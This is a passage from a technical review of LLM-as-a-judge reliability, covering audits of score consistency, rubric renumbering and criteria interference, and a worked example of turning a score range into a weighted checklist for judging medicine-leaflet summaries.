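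Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. They broke ties in the ordinary scores at random. The table shows how often a judge gave the preferred response in a pair the higher score, and the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and reference ratings from people or GPT-4. Both are averages across several datasets.

| Judge | Pairs: ordinary | Pairs: weighted | Correlation: ordinary | Correlation: weighted |
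|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 0.55 | 0.16 |

For the first three judges, weighting improved the choice between two responses but barely changed the correlation. This would make sense if weighting helped mainly by breaking ties. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts also differed. The prompt for weighted scores was shorter, used a range of 0 to 10, described only the two ends of that range, and required a number with no written feedback.

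The Qwen judges did worse with weighting. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to output probabilities that poorly reflect the information inside the model. They raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on pairs to 78% by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. However, the classifier learned from examples labelled good or bad, which gave it an outside standard that weighting alone does not provide.

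#### Why an average cannot supply a standard

The judge in the earlier example favours accuracy on half of its runs and concision on the rest. When it favours accuracy, it gives the accurate but wordy answer A a 4 and the brief but faulty answer B a 3. When it favours concision, it reverses the scores.

Both answers average 3.5. People who care most about accuracy would prefer A, and people who want short answers would prefer B. Averaging produces a stable tie, which is wrong for both groups. With a guideline that stated the weights for accuracy and brevity, the judge would pick a winner in one run.

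Averaging a judge's repeated scores for a text can also hide useful information. Scores split evenly between 2 and 8 have the same average as scores that are all 5, but the split may mean that the criteria can be read in two ways. Keeping the individual scores makes it possible to find such texts and clarify the guidelines.

### Consistent scores that are wrong

In the essay-scoring audit by Sunkavalli, 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000, with the exam's five official criteria in the prompt. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. The audit measures repeatability with a dependability coefficient:

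φ(k) = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σᵣ² / k)

Here σₑ² is the variance due to differences between essays, σᵣ² is the variance between repeated scores for the same essay, and k is the number of runs averaged. Using the panel's overall variances of 13,716 and 1,877, φ is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two runs.

Averaging more runs would have done little to improve accuracy. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 189 points lower than people did, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher. Sonnet's root mean squared error was 243 points when three runs were averaged. If its run-to-run variance was typical of the panel, unlimited further runs would have reduced the error only to about 242. Correcting the 189-point shift would have reduced it to about 153.

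Some of the remaining error may be in the human scores, which came from websites that mark practice essays and give only one set of scores per essay. The audit also used four sets of American essays that two trained people had marked. There was only one set on which the best judge came closer to the human marks than a second trained marker did.

Lowering the temperature made the judges more consistent while barely changing how harsh they were. The temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but setting it to 0 moved average scores by no more than 9 points. Changing the model version had a much larger effect on scores, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rerunning either version alone would not reveal this difference.

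Smaller judges can be even more consistent and still agree poorly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) ran Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B locally on 300 responses written by a small GPT-2 model. The prompt listed five criteria, including correctness and clarity, and described five score bands between 0 and 100. Nine people also scored every response.

| Judge | Same score on all three runs | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error | Average gap |
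|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | +9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent but less accurate judge. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.026 with people's scores. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the poor results. The judges also agreed more closely with each other (0.531) than with people, so checking one judge against the other would have given false reassurance.

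Tiwari does not state the judges' temperature, and a low setting could explain much of their consistency. The paper describes the rubric only as part of the judges' prompt, so the human raters may have applied a different standard. Even so, a rubric that described the score bands was not enough to make these judges accurate.

### Comparing a new prompt with an unchanged rerun

When a new prompt changes a judge's verdicts, some of them might have changed even with the old prompt. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this by also rerunning each prompt unchanged. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 mathematics and coding questions from Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders, giving a verdict from −2 to 2 each time. A positive average was a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average was a win for o3-mini, and zero was a tie.

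All the runs took place on one day, at temperature 0 and with the same version of GPT-4.1. The prompts differed in several ways at once:

- The default prompt had the judge write its own answer, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. The criteria were helpfulness, relevance and concision, each with a definition, followed by creativity and missing information. The judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict.
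- The label-only prompt kept those criteria but asked for a verdict with no explanation. It also dropped the judge's own answer, the instruction to correct mistakes and a sentence about ambiguous questions.
- The accuracy-first prompt kept the explanation but replaced the criteria. Correctness took priority, so a more helpful but less correct answer had to receive a lower rating. Helpfulness and safety were secondary. This prompt also dropped the judge's own answer, and it did not mention concision or creativity.

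Yorke also combined the accuracy-first criteria with label-only output, and tested each of the four prompts with an added sentence that described the task as coding assistance. All eight set-ups included criteria.

The table shows the four prompts without the added sentence. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models did equally well.

| Prompt | Overall score | Outcomes changed by an unchanged rerun | Outcomes different from default | Excess | Ties |
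|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 21.2% | | | 18.5% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 points | 21.1% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 points | 43.5% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 points | 52.7% |

The excess is the share of outcomes that differ from the default, minus the average of the two prompts' rerun rates. For the label-only prompt, it is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points. Adding this to the default prompt's 21.2% would be a mistake. The share of outcomes that changed was 20.5 points higher with the label-only prompt than when the default prompt was rerun. About three quarters of the accuracy-first prompt's apparent effect was ordinary variation between runs.

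The label-only prompt turned 31.4% of outcomes into ties but reversed the winner in only 4.0%. The extra ties may help explain why its results were so repeatable, since a judge that always declared a tie would give the same outcome every time. Writing an explanation probably adds variation too. Even at temperature 0, tiny differences in the computation can change one word of a long explanation, which can then change the text that follows.

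Stating a priority between the criteria did little to make the default judge more consistent. The rerun rate was 21.2% with the default prompt and 19.3% with the accuracy-first one, which is within the default's 95% confidence interval of 18.4% to 24.1%. With label-only output, the accuracy-first criteria lowered the rate from 5.6% to 2.0%, but ties also became more common.

The unstable outcomes were mostly close calls. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the default prompt's average verdict was zero, compared with about 5% for the clearest wins and losses. This fits the earlier model in which a text's score is least stable when its quality is near a cut. Yorke chose two models that were almost evenly matched, so the 21.2% is probably higher than it would be for most pairs. Yorke cites a 2026 study by Ayyagari in which between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed when four judges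 ran repeatedly at temperature 0.

The overall score reflected little of the instability because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, and the overall score rose by only about a point. This instability is tolerable when comparing the two models, but not when using individual verdicts as training data or to find failures.

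In an earlier set of runs, the default prompt gave one programming question's decisive win to a program that failed all three of the question's worked examples, over a program that passed them all. Repeating the default prompt three months later reversed the verdict, and the accuracy-first prompt also favoured the working program. This one case cannot show that the accuracy-first prompt is generally more accurate, and Yorke had known correct answers for almost none of the other questions.

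### What repeated runs can and cannot show

Repeated runs can show whether noise is limiting a judge's agreement with people. If a judge's scores have a reliability of ρ and its errors are random, the scores' correlation with any fixed standard cannot be higher than √ρ. At a reliability of 0.5, the limit for a single run is 0.71. Averaging four runs raises the reliability to 0.8 and the limit to 0.89, but the correlation will only get near that limit if the judge's underlying standard is close to the right one. Tiwari's judges were so consistent that noise hardly limited them, yet their correlations with people were 0.275 and 0.340.

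Rerunning one prompt cannot show why a judge's scores vary. The criteria may be vague, the text may fall near the boundary between two scores, or the temperature may cause the variation. To test whether missing criteria make scores inconsistent, researchers need to run the judge repeatedly with and without them, keeping the temperature and output format the same. Yamauchi and colleagues did this and found that criteria had little effect on GPT-4o's consistency when it wrote feedback first, but sometimes improved it when GPT-4o gave only a score.

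## Whether judges follow the guidelines they are given

Written guidelines can improve a judge's scores only if the judge applies them, and five audits from 2025 and 2026 examine whether judges do. Most of them change one part of the prompt, such as the numbers attached to the levels, and check whether the scores respond as they should.

The audits point to two separate failures. A judge may depart from its written guidelines, in which case better wording may not help. A judge may also follow the guidelines closely and still disagree with human graders, because it cannot apply an unwritten rule that the graders knew.

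### Renumbering the levels

The numbers in a rubric are only labels for its levels. If "excellent" changes from 5 to 1 and the other levels change to match, a judge that follows the descriptions should give different numbers but the same judgments. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests this with seven judges on five benchmarks.

Suppose the original levels are 5 for excellent, 4 for good, 3 for fair, 2 for poor and 1 for very poor. In the reversed version, 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor. A judge that considers a summary good should give it a 4 with the original rubric and a 2 with the reversed one. The researchers map reversed scores back to the original scale:

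remapped score = 6 − reversed score

If a judge gives a summary a 4 on the original scale and a 2 on the reversed scale, the two judgments match, because the reversed 2 converts to a 4. If the judge gives a 4 on the reversed scale as well, that score converts to a 2, and the judge has rated the same summary as both good and poor.

Some scores would change even without the reversal, so the researchers also ran the original prompt twice. They then calculated a deficit:

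deficit = agreement between the two original runs − agreement between an original and a reversed run

On SummEval, the reversal lowered Gemma 4 31B's agreement with its original scores by 16.9 percentage points, compared with only about 4 for GPT-5.4. Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores on an ordinary rerun and 80.8% after the reversal, while GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2% and 81.9%. Without subtracting the reversal figures from the rerun figures, the two models would look equally reliable.

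The table shows the deficits in percentage points. MT-Bench's figures are not comparable with the rest because it used ten levels and the others used five.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
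| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a larger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. Describing every score level didn't clearly help. BiGGen Bench was the only benchmark whose rubric did so, and GPT-4o-mini did about as badly there as on SummEval, where the prompt labelled only the two ends of the scale.

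On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which they could check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a criterion against something other than their own impression. The pattern has exceptions, including a large deficit for safety on BiGGen Bench.

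These figures probably overstate how often judges depart from a conventionally numbered rubric. A scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual, and people would also make mistakes with it. The printed prompts also instruct the judge to give a 5, the "top score", only to a nearly flawless text. The researchers state that they changed only the score scale in the reversed prompts. If that instruction stayed as printed, it contradicted the reversed scale and could have caused some of the disagreement. Even so, the results fit the numerical anchoring seen in judges given only a score range, and they suggest that a rubric reduces this anchoring but doesn't eliminate it.

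The proposed remedy is to score each text with both the ordinary and reversed versions, then average the results after remapping. Compared with a single ordinary run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, raising the Kendall correlation by up to 0.040. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so the researchers also compared the mixed average with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs. In 20 tests, the mixed average never clearly beat both. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Mixing keeps the result from depending on which direction a developer chooses, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy more than a second ordinary run would.

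### Reordering and relabelling the levels

A milder test keeps the highest score for the best level and changes only how the prompt presents the levels. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five level descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order. In other versions, they replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. The table shows the share of BiGGen Bench scores that differed from the scores given with the ordinary prompt.

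| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of the changes were probably a single point. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points across all texts, or about 1.2 points per changed score.

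Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report a rerun with nothing changed, so some of these scores might have changed anyway. In Yorke's experiment, where the judge also gave an explanation before its verdict, about a fifth of outcomes changed on such a rerun. The 46.2% for Qwen3 8B seems too high to be noise alone, but the figures for GPT-4o might be mostly noise.

The changes also did little harm to agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with those scores was 0.567 with the ordinary prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four altered ones. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised the correlation for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, by 0.004 to 0.032, but lowered it for two of them on FLASK. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending order, but these gains are too small and inconsistent to support a general rule.

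Adding a reference answer worth 5 changed 35% to 46% of BiGGen Bench scores, more than most other alterations did. This is not a departure from the guidelines, because a reference answer gives the judge new information, and adding one worth 5 produced some of the best agreement with people. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 caused more trouble, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the response a score similar to the reference's, whatever the response was like.

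### Judging several criteria at once

A rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls if the judge assesses each one separately, so developers often put them all in one prompt. Each criterion should then get the same verdict as it would alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* tests whether this holds for four open-weight judges on three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations with pass-or-fail checklists, ResearchQA has scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, and FLASK has three criteria scored from 1 to 5.

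In the table, "verdicts" is the share of individual verdicts that stayed the same when the judge assessed all the criteria together. "Responses" is the share of responses for which every verdict stayed the same.

| Judge | HealthBench: verdicts | HealthBench: responses | ResearchQA: verdicts | ResearchQA: responses | FLASK: verdicts | FLASK: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% | 70.1% | 41% |
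| Qwen3 14B | 87.4% | 34% | 76.8% | 23% | 72.2% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.9% | 22% | 77.4% | 22% | 72.0% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% | 71.1% | 12% | 60.9% | 24% |

Random variation explains little of this, because the judges repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when rerun with nothing changed. The figures for whole responses are low partly because every verdict on a response has to stay the same. If each of ten verdicts has an 89% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only about 31% of the time.

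Criteria interfered with each other more when the judge scored more of them together. On ResearchQA, Qwen3 32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 points when it judged eight. Shuffling the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed verdicts.

One FLASK response filled a blank in a sentence about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term and no citation. Qwen3 14B gave it 3 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged the two criteria separately. When it judged them together, it raised comprehension to 4, lowered factuality to 2, and commented more harshly on factuality.

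The researchers treated the separate verdict as the right one and trained each judge to reason about a criterion in a group as it would alone. For Qwen3 8B on ResearchQA, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when criteria were grouped rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. But the separate verdict isn't always better. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3 8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged the criteria together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. After training, it agreed on only 73.1% when judging them together. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can supply useful context. GPT-4.1 is also an LLM judge, however, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a verdict is correct.

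Other results favour separate calls more clearly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), accuracy fell in seven of eight tests when judges assessed criteria together in one call instead of separately. The smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5 3B, became more lenient, while the effects on the larger gpt-oss-20B were smaller.

Human graders, too, often let their impression of one trait affect their scores for the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it for LLM judges and two human raters on two sets of American school essays, using the same trait scores for all of them. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the worse of the two people on either set. Interference is still a reason to separate the criteria, but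 these results don't suggest that people are better than LLM judges at keeping one criterion from affecting another.

A judge can assess each criterion and then give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from those assessments. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that judges' own criterion scores explained between 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in their overall verdicts. Even if the rubric gave no weights, the figure would be close to 100% for a judge that applied any fixed weights of its own. Random variation in the verdicts would also lower the figure, so hidden preferences don't account for all of the unexplained variation.

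### Predicting verdicts from the criteria alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the response. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, had assessed HealthBench responses from four other models.

On the main HealthBench set, the more common verdict made up 78% to 89% of the total, depending on which model wrote the responses, so a classifier could be right most of the time by always giving that verdict. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for passes and fails, so this strategy would score only 50%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%.

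Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts could be predictable from the criterion alone, which Bagaria and colleagues argue should not happen. For example, most medical answers will pass "advises the user to see a doctor", and many will fail a criterion that requires the correct starting dose of a second-line drug.

The researchers consider such explanations unlikely because the classifier never saw the response, but this doesn't follow, since a criterion's text is good evidence of its difficulty. The researchers also say they have not established a cause. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts would be a useful check. If it predicted those equally well, the association would mostly reflect difficulty, but if it predicted the judge's verdicts much better, the judge might be reacting to the wording.

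Bagaria and colleagues ran two tests that were more direct. First, for each of 493 criteria, they had another model write one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Random verdicts would be right on both responses in 25% of pairs, so the judge was not much better than chance.

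In the second test, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. This is weaker evidence than the first result, though it looks worse, because a response can fail both a criterion and its apparent opposite. If an answer never mentions a drug, it fails both "recommends the drug" and "recommends against the drug". In nearly all the unchanged verdicts, the judge failed the response both times.

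Both tests used a small, old judge, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the altered responses and criteria, although the researchers inspected them. Larger judges have this problem too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports "substantial noise" when leading models check individual rubric items for research and coding tasks. A review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), describes experiments in which judges often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

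### Standards the graders knew but the rubric left out

Sometimes the judge's reading of the text is defensible and the human scores depart from it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had five judges apply the same criteria to 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were language models. Jev and Perplexity's Decider were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

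Seven of the nine sets of items had criteria with several ordered levels. On six of those seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than people did. On all seven, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent, so the errors must have had some shared cause.

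After reviewing the errors, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people were applying conventions that were not in the criteria. The table gives four of their examples.

| What people rated | What the judges read | What people seem to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | The middle level has "some errors" | Judged the errors against what learners of that age usually write |
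| Whether a chatbot's reply is engaging (PersonaChat) | The top level is "very interesting" or has an interesting fact | Compared the reply with others in the dataset |
| Accuracy of long answers (LFQA) | The top level is "entirely accurate" | Gave the top level to some answers with factual errors |
| Use of a supplied fact (Topical-Chat) | The reply uses the fact well | Passed replies when no fact was supplied |

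The essays show the largest effect. Trained raters had scored them from 1 to 5 on six traits, and two raters gave the same score 51.4% of the time. Jev matched the human label 13.4% of the time, and the language models matched it between 14.1% and 29.8% of the time. Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did but scored them too harshly, and adding one level to all of its scores raised its matches to 50.4%. In the model of weights and cuts, its cuts were in the wrong place. The judges Kucia and colleagues tested on ELLIPSE were also too harsh.

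The wording of the levels seems to affect how often judges match the label. For grammar, the levels differ only in whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no". Raters who had trained on learners' essays knew how many errors each word stood for, but the judges had to guess. Jev and the language models matched the grammar label at most 19.0% of the time. For cohesion, the levels describe things a reader can point to, such as transitional phrases, and the same judges matched the label 35.8% to 44.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a human rater.

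In the Topical-Chat example, the language models were arguably right. Eighteen replies came from conversations with no supplied fact, yet the human majority passed all 18 on using the fact well. Each language model failed 12 or 13 of them, and one of Gemini's explanations was that there was no fact to use. In LFQA, two of three people rated one answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. The language models' explanations described these televisions as LCD screens with LED backlights. In cases like these, a judge that followed the criteria more closely would agree less with the human labels.

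This explanation is exploratory, because Rao and Callison-Burch found the conventions by studying the errors they were trying to explain. Judges may also share a tendency to avoid top scores, or a bias from similar training data. On ELLIPSE, the researchers' own wording described the top level as "native-like facility", which could have made the judges harsher. They compared the criteria with the raters' guidelines only for ELLIPSE, so some of the other conventions may have been in written instructions that the judges didn't receive.

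One version of the Decider, given the same essay criteria and no examples, matched the human label 51.0% of the time, as often as the raters matched each other. This result is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the account. The Decider's published list of training sources doesn't include ELLIPSE, and nothing else disclosed about it explains the result. At least some models may therefore be able to recover the missing convention without extra text.

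Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same criteria to untrained human readers. If those readers scored the essays as harshly as the judges did, the wording of the criteria would be the likely cause. If they scored them like the trained raters, the judges would be misreading a rubric that ordinary people understand. Another test would be to give the judges sample essays for each level and see whether the gap between their scores and the trained raters' closed.

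### Whether a range-only prompt would avoid these problems

None of the five audits compared a rubric with a range-only prompt, so they can't show that a judge does better without one. A rubric can't help as much when the judge doesn't always follow it, but one that the judge follows most of the time may still be better than none.

On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's scores correlated better with human scores when it had written criteria, even though it applied them imperfectly. In the audit by Li and colleagues, reordering or relabelling the levels changed about 17% to 24% of its scores but moved the correlation by less than 0.03. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria from a prompt without a reference answer, the correlation fell by 0.151. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

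Removing the rubric would not stop the numbers from influencing a judge's scores, because without level descriptions the judge has little else to go on. GPT-5-mini's scores shifted much less between ranges once its prompt explained what the highest and lowest scores meant. Interference between criteria is a stronger argument for simplifying a prompt, but developers can deal with it by judging each criterion in a separate call. For judges that drift from the text, developers can use methods such as RULERS, which requires the judge to cite evidence for every score, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

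When a rubric leaves scoring conventions unstated, the judge needs more guidance. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried higher reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same three companies, and the low scores persisted, so a better judge can't be relied on to make up for the missing information. A prompt that gives only a score range would omit the same conventions and everything the rubric does state. If a school wants its judge to mark learners' essays as its teachers do, it needs to tell the judge that the writers are learners and show it what a typical 3 looks like.

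## How to write scoring guidelines into a judging prompt

A developer can turn a range-only prompt such as "Rate this answer from 1 to 10" into full scoring guidelines one step at a time. Suppose a language model has to summarize, for patients, the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The medicine in this example is a fictional painkiller, and its leaflet contains these facts:

- The tablets treat joint pain in adults.
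- The dose is one tablet twice a day with food, and the maximum is two tablets in 24 hours.
- People who have had a stomach ulcer must not take them.
- People who take blood thinners must not take them.
- Anyone who vomits blood or has black stools needs medical help at once.
- Common side effects are indigestion and dizziness.
- The tablets must stay below 25°C.

The model writes this summary:

> This tablet eases joint pain and starts working within 20 minutes. Take one tablet twice a day with food, and never take more than two in 24 hours. Do not take it if you have ever had a stomach ulcer. Get medical help at once if you vomit blood or your stools turn black.

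The summary is short and clear, but it omits the warning about blood thinners and mentions 20 minutes, which the leaflet does not. A judge given only the score range could reasonably give it a 9 because it is readable and has one omission, or a 3 because it could lead to serious bleeding.

### From a score range to a checklist

The first step is to name the criteria and supply the leaflet, so that the judge can compare the two texts.

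> Rate this summary of the attached leaflet from 1 to 10 for accuracy, coverage, plain language and length.

Naming the quality to be scored settles what counts, so the prompt gives no reason to reward a friendly tone, for example. In the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues, naming the quality produced about two thirds of a full rubric's average benefit.

The next step is to define each criterion.

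> Accuracy: the leaflet supports every statement. Coverage: the summary includes the purpose, the dose, everyone who must not take the medicine, and the symptoms that need urgent help. Plain language: a reader with no medical training would understand every sentence. Length: the summary has 80 words or fewer.

The definitions specify what each criterion's name means. Without them, "coverage" could include the storage temperature, and "accuracy" could mean agreement with general medical knowledge. Many painkillers may well work within 20 minutes, but the claim counts as an error under the prompt's definition of accuracy.

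The prompt still doesn't specify how good a summary must be to earn each score, so the developer describes the lowest and highest scores.

> 10: the summary fully meets all four criteria. 1: most statements are wrong, or the summary is of no use to a patient.

With written scoring guidelines, a judge doesn't have to decide whether a 10 is for a faultless summary or merely a good one. Describing only the highest and lowest scores was enough in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, and a similar instruction made GPT-5-mini's scores more consistent across score ranges.

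A borderline example then fixes a point in the middle.

> Example: a summary that is accurate, complete and short, but includes "contraindicated in peptic ulceration" without explaining it, earns a 7.

The example shows the judge how much one unexplained phrase should lower a summary's score. An obviously good or bad summary would be a less useful example, because the judge would probably score it correctly anyway.

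Graded examples seem to help, though not every time. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested them on 819 yes-or-no verdicts about college students' chemistry answers. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on human-graded answers reached 86.8%, so a developer with many human grades may get better results by training a model on them than by putting them in a prompt.

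The criteria can also conflict. An extra warning makes a summary longer, and a precise medical term may be harder to understand. A rule can settle these cases.

> Accuracy and coverage matter more than plain language and length. A summary that gives a wrong dose or omits a "do not take" warning cannot score above 4.

The judge no longer has to choose how to weigh a summary's safety against its readability. The sample summary lacks a warning, so a score of 9 is now clearly wrong.

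Even with this rule, the judge has to combine everything into one number, and nobody can see how. The last step replaces the range with yes-or-no items. The judge answers each item separately, and a program adds up the weights. The weights fix how much each fault lowers the score, and the answers show which faults the judge found.

| Item | Weight | Sample summary | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purpose of the medicine | 2 | yes | 2 |
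| Gives the correct dose and daily maximum | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Warns people who have had a stomach ulcer not to take it | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Warns people who take blood thinners not to take it | 4 | no | 0 |
| Gives both symptoms that need urgent medical help | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Has no unexplained medical terms | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Has 80 words or fewer | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Makes a claim that has no support in the leaflet | −3 | yes | −3 |

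#### Calculating the score

Autorubric is open-source software for judging with rubrics. For a checklist with at least one positive weight, its formula is

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / W₊

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, vᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The software sets negative results to 0. The sample summary earns 18 of a possible 25 points, so its score is 0.72.

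The formula doesn't include the rule about missing warnings, so in the final version the program caps the score at 0.40 for any summary that fails the dose item or either "do not take" item. The sample summary's final score is therefore 0.40. Without the cap, it would score 0.72 even though it could harm someone.

Items the judge cannot assess also need a scoring rule. Autorubric lets a judge answer "cannot assess", and one of its settings then leaves the item out of the calculation. With that setting, if the judge gave this answer for the warning about blood thinners, the sample summary would score 18 out of 21, or 0.86, and the cap might not apply. For a safety warning, it is better to count "cannot assess" as a no.

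The length item doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of code can count to 80 without mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot replies, it caught 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

### HealthBench: a checklist written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench uses the same design on a much larger scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of physician-written criteria at about 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. A criterion can add or subtract points.

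OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had judged whether responses met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the grader's macro-F1 was 0.709. This measure starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict, "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of times the grader and the physician both chose it, FP is the number of times only the grader did, and FN is the number of times only the physician did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Like balanced accuracy, it is low for a grader that always chooses the more common verdict. In the HealthBench data, 77.0% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", but a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical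 benchmark, also uses macro-F1.

A macro-F1 of 0.709 is far from perfect, but physicians also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. In their own analysis of 60,896 physician verdicts, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly over responses that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

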